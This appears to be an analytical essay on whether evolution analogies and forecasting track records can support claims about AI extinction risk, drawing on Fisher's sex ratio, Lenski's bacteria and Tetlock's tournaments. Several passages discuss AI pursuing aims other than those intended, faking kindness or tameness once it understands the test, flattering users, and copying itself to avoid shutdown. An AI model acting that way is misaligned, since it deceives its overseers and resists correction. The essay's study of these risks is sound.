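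One clear case is enough to show that strong selection for a result needn't produce a creature that wants that result. A participant in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* says that the analogy between evolution and AI was originally meant to make this point. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or how far a creature's aims usually end up from the target.

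Yudkowsky imagines aliens trying to forecast what humans would like to eat, knowing that our ancestors needed fat, sugar and salt. They might predict that we would love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they would fail to predict ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes a test of this idea, in which a blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it to about ten people. Six of them filled in a survey, and all six rated the snack at least 7 out of 10. Three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one scored them equally. The tasters were volunteers rather than a random sample, but the aliens' prediction about taste held up quite well.

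The aliens did badly at predicting what shops sell. Yudkowsky asked in the comments why nobody was betting that such a delicious snack would be a commercial success. Commenters answered that bears are much harder to farm than cows, and one added that people can digest far more fat when it is mixed with water, as in cream. Perhaps the aliens could have worked this out too. Another commenter doubted it and asked for an equally good prediction about some fact of evolution that the predictor didn't already know, but nobody supplied one.

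Forecasting people's moral values would have been harder still. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider two fictional aliens from the book who try to predict what the apes on the savannah will one day care about. The aliens would have to foresee that the apes would form societies and argue about morals, and how those arguments would go, including the part that Christian universalism would play in ending slavery.

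An observer of human evolution could have predicted a taste for fat and sugar, but probably not ice cream or the abolition of slavery. An observer who understood that genes give people tastes and urges rather than plans for spreading their genes could also have predicted that human aims would diverge from genetic fitness once people had enough technology. The argument about AI depends on this second forecast, which seems reasonable.

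The example of evolution doesn't show how large the gap between a mind's aims and what it was selected for will be, though. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human genes have done very well so far. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that technology has only started to pull our aims away from fitness, and more than half of all countries now have birth rates too low to replace their populations. Still, a prediction that clever apes would stop leaving descendants would not have come true yet. The size of the gap matters a great deal for the claim that AI would drive humans extinct, since even modest concern for people might save them.

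### Is training like natural selection?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks the ice cream example misleads people about where selection acts. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he compares the human genome to an AI's training code, and the connections in a person's brain to an AI's weights. Natural selection changes the genome. The genome sets up a learning brain and influences which experiences that brain finds rewarding. But people acquire most of their wants during their own lives, and they come to love ice cream by eating it and enjoying it.

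Pope treats Stone Age humans and modern humans as two training runs on different data. AI developers worry about a different case, in which one system is trained in one environment and then used in another. Two separate runs usually differ more than one system does in two settings, so Pope thinks the analogy makes AI look less stable than it is. The lesson he draws from ice cream is that developers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things.

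Pope also points out that no Stone Age human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when all you can do is shape the fuselage before takeoff. An AI that learns from human writing, by contrast, will have some concept of human values while its developers are still training it.

These are good reasons not to read contraception as a forecast about AI, but they don't show that training works. Pope admits that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. Soares's account of flattering chatbots fits Pope's terms rather well, and it shows the problem without appealing to evolution. He told Greenberg that if users gave a thumbs up to both help and flattery, nothing in the training data indicated which the developers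 wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training is very unlike natural selection, but they think the differences make matters worse. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement, argues that the human genome, with about 3 billion DNA letters (roughly 750 megabytes), is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. In their account, making people who really were friendly was a simple way for evolution to make people who looked friendly. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it needs that simple solution less.

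Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about empathy. A primate can predict other primates by using its own brain as a model of theirs, and it feels some of the pain it imagines, which is why we wince when somebody drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse. They write that they would be saddened, but not shocked, if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures like us, and they expect kindness to be much less likely in an AI.

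The argument may be right, but the more training differs from natural selection, the less we can learn from human evolution about what training will do. Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite contraception as evidence that training will go wrong and also set aside human kindness because training is so different. They can still use evolution as an example of selection missing its target, but then they need direct evidence about gradient descent.

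Some critics of the book prefer a different comparison. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is less like natural selection than like breeding, in which people have a result in mind and choose which animals to keep. Breeding for friendliness has worked at least once. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness. By the tenth generation about 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, and by the twentieth about 35%.

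Breeders also get traits they didn't want, such as pugs that struggle to breathe. And selection works only on what the selector can detect. Tigers are bright orange because the deer they hunt can't tell orange from green. If a line of foxes acts tame for twenty generations, the foxes probably are tame, because they don't know what the breeder is looking for. The comparison with breeding therefore supports the view that developers can shape an AI's aims, but only until the AI understands the test.

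### Chimpanzees and spaceships

The ability argument starts from how closely chimpanzees and people are related. Their lineages split roughly six or seven million years ago. In his comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but not 10% of the environmental impact, and that they have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

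Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it never favored anyone for understanding nuclear physics. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could later build a nuclear plant. Yudkowsky inferred that the space of possible minds contains places where a small change in design produces a large gain in many abilities at once. If natural selection could reach such a place without foresight, AI developers could too.

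Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing selected them to be useful. Natural selection can change the trait it acts on gradually while other traits jump. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group may gain enormously. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers do aim at usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find and use such changes early, while the resulting systems are still weak.

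Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that we should expect the curve to look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for generality, and he found it plausible that the first general AI would be weaker than a human. But he called the rest an argument from ignorance, because even if the human case doesn't carry over to AI, it doesn't follow that AI will improve smoothly. He is right, but that doesn't mean AI will jump either. The human case shows only that big jumps from small changes are possible, which Christiano has to allow for.

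*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits Christiano's reply into two questions. It gives a 50% chance that simple changes could have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons* (1969). The essay also suggests that an engineer who had never seen culture probably would not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

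The essay also gives a reason why culture might have taken off abruptly even under steady selection. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The chain of copies then lasts about 1/(1 − p) steps on average, which is 10 at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Equal improvements in accuracy lengthen the chain by more as accuracy rises. If the usefulness of an important AI skill grows in the same way, aiming at usefulness won't make progress in that skill smooth.

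Pope explains the human jump more specifically. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Natural selection updates the genome once in that time. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Even if culture saved only one ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

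Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable unused resource, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model. If so, the human jump came from removing a bottleneck that AI doesn't have. He still thinks takeoff could be fast, for example once AIs contribute more to AI research than people do, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human jump.

Quintin Pope argues that if we understand why humans pulled ahead, and the reason doesn't apply to AI, nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Pope is right that a known mechanism is better than an analogy. But biologists don't agree on why humans pulled ahead, and chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their elders,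 so some culture existed before humans. While the cause remains uncertain, the human case deserves some weight.

Human evolution is the best evidence for a sudden jump in ability, but it is a strange basis for confidence about where AI will end up. Nobody watching apes five million years ago would have had good grounds to predict a Moon landing.

### A population that starts at 80% female

Biology has at least one famous outcome that theorists can predict without tracing how evolution reaches it. Most animal species have about as many males as females, and Ronald Fisher explained why in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930).

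Every animal in such a species has one father and one mother, so the males together have exactly as many offspring as the females together. Members of the rarer sex therefore have more offspring on average. If 800 females and 200 males produce 1,000 young, for example, the females average 1.25 offspring each and the males average 5.

Most mothers in this population have eight daughters for every two sons. A mother with ten young in that ratio will have 8 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 20 grandchildren. A mother whose genes lead her to have five of each will have 5 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 31.25, and a mother with ten sons will have 50. Genes for having sons therefore spread, and males become more common. The table shows how the advantage of having sons changes as this happens, in a population that stays at 1,000.

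| Share of females | Offspring per female | Offspring per male |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.67 |

When a population is 80% female, a son gives his parents as many grandchildren, on average, as four daughters, so genes for having sons spread. At 60% female, a son gives them as many as one and a half daughters. The advantage disappears at 50%, and if males become the majority, genes for having daughters spread instead.

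The philosopher Elliott Sober used Fisher's argument in *Equilibrium Explanation* (1983) to challenge the view that we explain an event by describing what caused it. The argument leaves out which mutations occurred, in what order, and whether the population began with too many females or too many males. It shows that the population would have ended up near 50% female in any of these cases. Sober called this an equilibrium explanation and thought it was more informative than the actual history. This kind of explanation is probably the clearest scientific model for what Yudkowsky wants to say about AI.

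We can be confident in Fisher's argument because it identifies the force that corrects departures from the equilibrium. The argument requires that parents differ genetically in the ratio of sons to daughters they have, that sons and daughters take about the same resources to raise, and that animals find mates across the whole population.

When a condition fails, the theory predicts a different end. In some parasitic wasps, the young of a few mothers mate with each other before the daughters fly off, so extra sons mostly compete with their own brothers. William Hamilton showed in 1967 that with n mothers, the share of sons should settle at (n − 1)/2n, which is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Biologists have since found that wasps follow this pattern fairly closely.

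The theory also passes the gradualists' test, because anyone who knows the predicted end can also predict the direction of change at every step. In 1990, David Conover and David Van Voorhees reported a test of this in the Atlantic silverside, a fish whose sex depends partly on the temperature of the water it grows up in. They kept populations at temperatures that produced far more of one sex than the other. Over the following generations, the rarer sex became more common until the two were about equal.

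Selection settles the population's sex ratio, but the ratio within each family can still vary at equilibrium. When the sexes are equally common, sons and daughters each bring two grandchildren on average, so a mother with ten sons can expect as many grandchildren as a mother with ten daughters.

### Replaying the tape of life

The sex ratio is a single number, but there is a much older debate about whether selection also leads to predictable kinds of animal. Stephen Jay Gould made that debate famous in *Wonderful Life* (1989), his book about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed roughly 508 million years old that contains many strange animals with no obvious living relatives. Gould argued that nobody at the time could have predicted which of them would survive. He thought that if we could rewind the tape of life and play it again, we would get a very different world, almost certainly without humans.

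Gould had praised Simon Conway Morris's work on those same fossils, but Conway Morris came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same design. Octopuses and vertebrates have camera-like eyes. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have streamlined bodies with fins. Birds, bats and pterosaurs each evolved wings. Conway Morris concluded that life has few workable solutions, and that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

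Examples of convergent evolution are strong for features that physics dictates. Any large animal that chases prey through water will do better with a streamlined body, whatever its ancestors looked like. Intelligence that builds technology is a weaker case, since it has appeared only once on Earth as far as anyone knows. A list of convergences also leaves out the lineages that lived in similar conditions for just as long and evolved something else, or nothing. We would need to count those lineages to know how reliable convergence is.

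### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988, Richard Lenski began replaying evolution on a small scale by starting twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain in identical flasks of sugary broth. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Lenski's group also froze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants.

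All twelve populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. After 50,000 generations, a typical population grew about 70% faster than its ancestor when the two shared a flask. In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski (2013) fitted a simple curve to the first 20,000 generations, and it predicted the later ones well. The curve rises with no upper limit, so one of the most predictable things about the experiment is the path of improvement, which has no end as far as anybody can tell.

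The broth also contains more than ten times as much citrate as glucose. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present, and for about 31,000 generations none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to. Then one did, and in 2003 its flask turned unusually cloudy because the population had grown several times larger. None of the other populations had evolved this ability by generation 75,000.

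Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) used the frozen samples to test whether this was luck. They restarted the successful population from many points in its past. Citrate use evolved again in some of the new populations, all of which began with cells from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made citrate use easier to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before any change was visible in the flask.

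The citrate result gives some support to both camps in the AI debate. An observer who tracked only growth rates would have had no warning, because the preparatory mutations did not show up in that measure. But the first bacteria to eat citrate used it very poorly, and they remained a minority for some 1,500 generations, or more than seven months, before further mutations let them dominate the flask. Someone who tested directly for citrate use during that time would have seen the change coming.

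Other biologists asked whether citrate use is really rare. Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as nearly the only food, so that cells which couldn't use it starved. They obtained 46 separate citrate-eating strains, some in as few as 12 generations. Lenski's bacteria got glucose every day and went hungry only briefly, so partial progress towards using citrate gave them almost no advantage. This is close to Christiano's point about chimpanzees. An ability that looks like a freak event under indirect selection can appear routinely when somebody selects for it.

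Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos reviewed the wider evidence in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018). They found that closely related lineages evolve in similar ways surprisingly often, especially in overall performance, and that outcomes diverge more as lineages accumulate separate histories. They also warned that nobody has a good count of how often convergence occurs.

Later work has refined this. Alejandro Couce and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of disabling nearly every gene in Lenski's bacteria at several points over 50,000 generations. The share of harmful mutations barely changed, and very helpful ones became rarer, much as theory would suggest. The set of helpful mutations changed quickly, although many of the genes involved were still predictable.

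Daniel Mills and colleagues (2025) questioned how much we can infer from innovations that appear only once in the history of life, including human intelligence. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without a trace, or the first to succeed may have shut out later ones. If they are right, the fact that something happened only once is poor evidence that it was unlikely, and Gould's argument that human intelligence was an accident is weaker than it looks.

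### Which kind of forecast is a forecast about AI's aims?

The easiest evolved outcomes to forecast are those that selection directly favors, such as faster growth in microbes kept in a flask, and those that it restores when they drift, such as the sex ratio. Body shapes that suit many ways of life are harder to forecast. The hardest are innovations that depend on a particular sequence of earlier accidents and give no advantage until they are nearly complete.

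Forecasting that AIs will get better at whatever developers train them to do is like predicting the bacteria's growth rates, and hardly anyone in this dispute rejects that forecast. Forecasting that a powerful AI would gather resources, whatever its goals, is like predicting a streamlined body.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat human kindness more like citrate use. They write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evolution would almost certainly give different results if it ran again from around the jellyfish level. This puts them on Gould's side about values, though they are closer to Conway Morris about power. These positions are compatible, since the twelve populations converged on growth but not on citrate use. Someone in 1988 could also have made a good bet that any given population wouldn't be able to eat citrate, without knowing anything about the years to come.

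Pope thinks minds converge as well as abilities. *My Objections* argues that brains and the best AIs learn in similar ways, mostly by prediction with a smaller amount of reward, although AI researchers weren't trying to copy the brain. Most of the AIs' training data also comes from people. The rule in the 2018 review implies that an AI should resemble us more if its history is close to ours, but it is hard to say whether training on nearly everything we have written counts as a shared history. Yudkowsky and Soares think it doesn't, because an AI can predict what people write without becoming like them, just as you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

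The experiment with starving bacteria is a problem for the comparison between kindness and citrate use. Direct selection made citrate use common, and developers select for kindness, or at least for behavior that looks like it, rather than waiting for it to arise by chance. But a bacterium must digest citrate to survive on it, whereas an AI can get a high score for kindness without being kind. The score doesn't favor any one of the aims that produce the same behavior in training, just as selection doesn't favor sons or daughters once the sexes are equal in number.

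Evolution therefore gives decent support to the forecast that an AI's aims will differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can specify beforehand. The extinction claim depends on a much more specific forecast, that those aims will include too little concern for people to keep them alive. Fisher could predict which way the sex ratio would move because he could show what pushed it back towards 50%, but nobody has shown that anything in training pushes an AI's concern for people towards zero.

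## Whether accuracy about the near future earns trust about the far future

There is no established law of how superintelligences behave, so many people judge the forecasters instead of the forecast. Barnett's demand for novel predictions reflects the idea that someone who is right about the path deserves more trust about the end. Probability theory can show how much more, and a few research projects have studied what we can infer about long-range forecasts from short-range accuracy.

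### What a failed forecast costs

Suppose you think a theory about AI has an even chance of being sound. The end it predicts has a 95% chance of happening if the theory is sound and a 20% chance if it isn't, because the same end could come about for some other reason. Your confidence in the end is therefore

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575.

The theory also implies a forecast about next year, which has a 70% chance of coming true if the theory is sound and a 50% chance if it isn't. Next year comes and the forecast fails. Imagine 1,000 theories like this one, of which 500 are sound. The forecast would fail for 150 of the sound ones and 250 of the unsound ones, so a theory whose forecast failed has a 150 in 400 chance of being sound, or 37.5%. Your confidence in the end should fall to

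0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.2 ≈ 0.48.

Further forecasts work the same way:

| Results so far | Chance that the theory is sound | Chance of the predicted end |
|---|---|---|
| Three hits | 73% | 75% |
| One hit | 58% | 64% |
| None | 50% | 57.5% |
| One miss | 37.5% | 48% |
| Three misses | 18% | 33% |

You would need to see eight correct near-term predictions in a row to become 90% confident in the predicted end state. Your confidence would stay between 20% and 95% however many near-term predictions succeeded or failed.

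The table assumes that the forecasts are independent apart from their shared dependence on the theory. Three forecasts about three benchmarks might all fail because developers bought fewer chips than expected, which would count as closer to one miss than to three. Bold forecasts also count for more than mild ones. If an event was 90% likely if the theory is true and 10% likely otherwise, a single miss would cut your confidence in the predicted endpoint to 27.5%, a bigger drop than three misses on the milder forecasts would cause.

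People who start with different levels of confidence in the theory can see the same misses and still disagree widely. Someone who began 95% sure of the theory would be 91% sure of the outcome it predicts, and still 80% sure of that outcome after three mild misses.

### Theories that imply nothing about the path

If the forecast about next year is equally likely to come true whether or not the theory is sound, your confidence in the predicted outcome stays at 57.5% whatever happens. A theorist who makes no forecasts about the path therefore neither gains nor loses trust when the path surprises everyone.

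So Yudkowsky can't get from 57.5% to near-certainty by pointing at events that his theory made no likelier than other theories did.

Gradualists can reply that a lack of forecasts about the path is itself a bad sign, because sound theories usually produce some. Suppose that 80% of sound theories and 50% of unsound ones make a testable prediction about the path. A theory that makes none would then have a 29% chance of being sound, and the outcome it predicts would have a 41% chance of happening. This reply is fair, but it depends entirely on which theories you compare Yudkowsky's with. Epidemiologists and astronomers can nearly always predict something along the way, whereas someone who says that your lottery ticket will lose has nothing to predict before the draw.

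### When a miss concerns a different premise

The worked example treats the whole theory as either sound or unsound, but Yudkowsky's view has several parts, and a forecast might test only one of them.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI's economic effects will arrive in one jump, and also that training doesn't give AI the aims developers want. You think each belief has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the other. However the economy behaves, you put the chance of a bad outcome at 95% if the belief about training is right and 20% if it is wrong. If AI then causes a gradual boom, your confidence in the first belief should fall, but your estimate of the chance of a bad outcome should stay at 57.5%. The failed economic forecast should change that estimate only if both forecasts depend on a common premise.

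The same is true of correct predictions. Kokotajlo complained in the 2024 exchange that most people used to deny both that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can) was coming and that it would kill everyone. Now, he said, they accept that it is coming and dismiss the rest as unfalsifiable. His irritation is understandable, because people who expected powerful AI when few others did deserve credit. But they deserve it mostly for their beliefs about how capable AI would become, and someone could share those beliefs while expecting AI to be friendly.

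All of a person's predictions depend on how well that person reasons. If Yudkowsky reached his views on economics and on training by the same sort of abstract argument, repeated failures in economics would be some reason to doubt that sort of argument elsewhere. How strong a reason depends on how well a person's accuracy carries over from one subject to another, and from forecasts one year ahead to forecasts fifty years ahead, which researchers can measure.

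### Turner's rule and the Second Coming

The example also illustrates Turner's rule that a possible gain in confidence has to be matched by a possible loss. Before next year's result, you give the forecast a 60% chance of coming true. Your confidence in the predicted endpoint will be 63.75% if the forecast comes true and 48.125% if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average 57.5%, which is your current confidence. Someone who plans to raise their confidence if the forecast comes true but keep it the same if it doesn't has therefore made an arithmetic mistake.

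The rule allows for the mathematician who learns something overnight, because thinking can change the figures in the calculation. If you found a gap in the argument and decided that the predicted outcome had only a 70% chance even if the theory was sound, your confidence would fall to 45%, slightly further than it falls after a failed forecast. So reasoning can raise or lower confidence as much as evidence can. But when one participant listed what had changed his mind over the years, much of it was observation. He had watched other people give invalid arguments about alignment and fail to learn from the flaws in their plans. Turner's rule does apply to observations like these, since those people could have reasoned well instead.

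A commenter raised a different objection to Kokotajlo's argument that two theories which agree until late are equally untested. The commenter compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he won't. His coming tomorrow would refute the second theory, but his not coming tomorrow would refute neither, so only the second can ever be refuted. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who holds the first theory must give some chance to his coming tomorrow, so each day he doesn't come is slight evidence against it.

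Evidence can count against both a theory that predicts an event and a theory that rules it out, but the risk to them is unequal. Suppose one theory holds that an event will happen within twenty years, with an equal chance in each year, and another holds that it will never happen. If you start at even odds, the first theory's probability falls only to 49% after a year without the event, and to 33% after ten. If the event happens, the second theory's probability drops to zero at once.

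This works only because the first theory has a deadline. The commenter took *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay MIRI posted on its blog in 2007, and extracted a series of predictions, including that an AI can make money and that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis. None of these predictions could fail in any particular year, because the essay gave no dates for them.

Kokotajlo thought that talk of falsifiability was more useful for judging people than for judging theories. He wrote that pundits and fortune-tellers avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect, while the best forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. He rated MIRI above the average intellectual on this measure but below some others who worry about AI, and he thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete records than Yudkowsky. That would be a reason to trust them over Yudkowsky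 about where AI ends up only if good short-range forecasters are also good at long range.

### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

There is little evidence on this, partly because old forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, only a few percent lower, but the forecast gave no probability or margin of error, so nobody can say whether it was right.

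*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test so far. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 specialists in world politics for numerical forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and scored the last of their forecasts in 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verified nuclear test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes.

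Tetlock used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Average score over all periods | Experts on the topic | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
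| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

When experts on nuclear proliferation gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for well-educated outsiders. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested bombs the next year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

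Experts on borders had no advantage, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors on that topic grew about two and a half times as fast. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a theory of what it takes to build a bomb rests on firmer science than a theory of why countries break up.

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, the group that did better at five years also did better at 25, and its accuracy declined more slowly, which gives gradualists some support. But the near and far forecasts were about the same question and the same countries, so the same knowledge helped with both. Forecasting AI companies' revenue this year takes different knowledge from forecasting the aims of a later superintelligence.

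The study is also small, and its designers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Choosing questions this way can make long-range forecasting look easier than it is. The blogger niplav found a similar effect on two prediction websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Forecasts made long before the answer was known were less accurate, but questions that took a long time to resolve didn't get worse forecasts than questions that resolved quickly. This is probably because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future.

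### Two groups that agree about 2097

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This is much closer to the AI case, because it is about a catastrophe of a kind that nobody in the study could have practiced forecasting. The average answers were:

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
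| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No such war had happened by 2022, so the experts, who had given lower figures, scored better. We could now trust them more about 2097, but it would make no difference, because the two groups give almost the same answer.

The experts and the other group seem to have reached similar hundred-year estimates in different ways. The experts gave a 5% chance over ten years and 40% over a hundred, which is what a constant risk implies (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%). The other group gave 13% over ten years and 42% over a hundred, but a constant risk would have made the second figure 75%. These are averages, so the comparison is rough, but the other group either expected the danger to fade or didn't allow enough for the longer period. People often don't allow enough for longer periods, and the same mistake appears in the forecasts about bombs and borders.

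The experts' good scores also depend on events that might have gone differently. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Nobody can tell from one run of history whether the experts saw that the risk was low or were lucky. People who give a low probability to an AI disaster will likewise look accurate unless one happens.

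Tetlock and colleagues imagine a debate between skeptics, who think long-range forecasting is hopeless, and moderates, who think good forecasters keep some of their advantage. The moderates argue that you can give a good record zero weight only if you are certain that some abrupt break will make everything learned so far useless. Yudkowsky expects something like such a break, but unless he is certain of it, he should still give some weight to people's records on the near future.

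### A tournament about extinction

Tetlock's earlier work had shown that a few people are consistently better than others at forecasting events a year or so ahead. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2011–2015 tournament sponsored by the US intelligence research agency IARPA confirmed that researchers can find these people, known as superforecasters, by tracking their accuracy. Nobody knew whether their skill extended to forecasts about the end of the century.

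The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock helped found, brought superforecasters together with experts on various threats to humanity for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. Participants could earn rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

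Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Participants who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a result soon. They may be right, but people who sincerely hold the discontinuity view would also produce this pattern, because they expect ordinary years followed by a catastrophe. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which explanation is right.

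### Who was right by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarized the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
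|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But they all came from the same general improvement in language models. If we count them as one result and use the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between.

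Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and assuming that the current trend continues. Yudkowsky told Christiano that good forecasters on both sides extend straight lines in the near term, and these results suggest that it is hard to do better. If so, near-term accuracy mostly reflects skill at extending current trends.

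The most important result for this dispute comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill and views about AI risk could still be modestly linked. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, especially when many of them concern hydrogen or carbon capture and the participants are about equally good. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in their scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15. With 169 people, chance would produce a correlation at least that large in about one in twenty studies even if there were no true link. So the result is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it does mean neither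 side can currently claim to have the better forecasters.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed experts about computers that could have experiences of their own, and tested how well participants could predict their own group's answers. Only four of about fifty correlations between this skill and their other answers were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. The organizers add that skill at predicting colleagues' answers may reveal little about the accuracy of one's own views.

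### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also tested more directly whether people who disagree about 2100 could find an event before 2030 that would settle part of their disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), followed by a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

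Participants read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. Afterwards, each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The worriers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worriers' change came from events outside the debate. Of the six who became less worried, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

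The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the disagreement between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

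Gradualists often want forecasts about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these were weak cruxes. The worriers' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, because they put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

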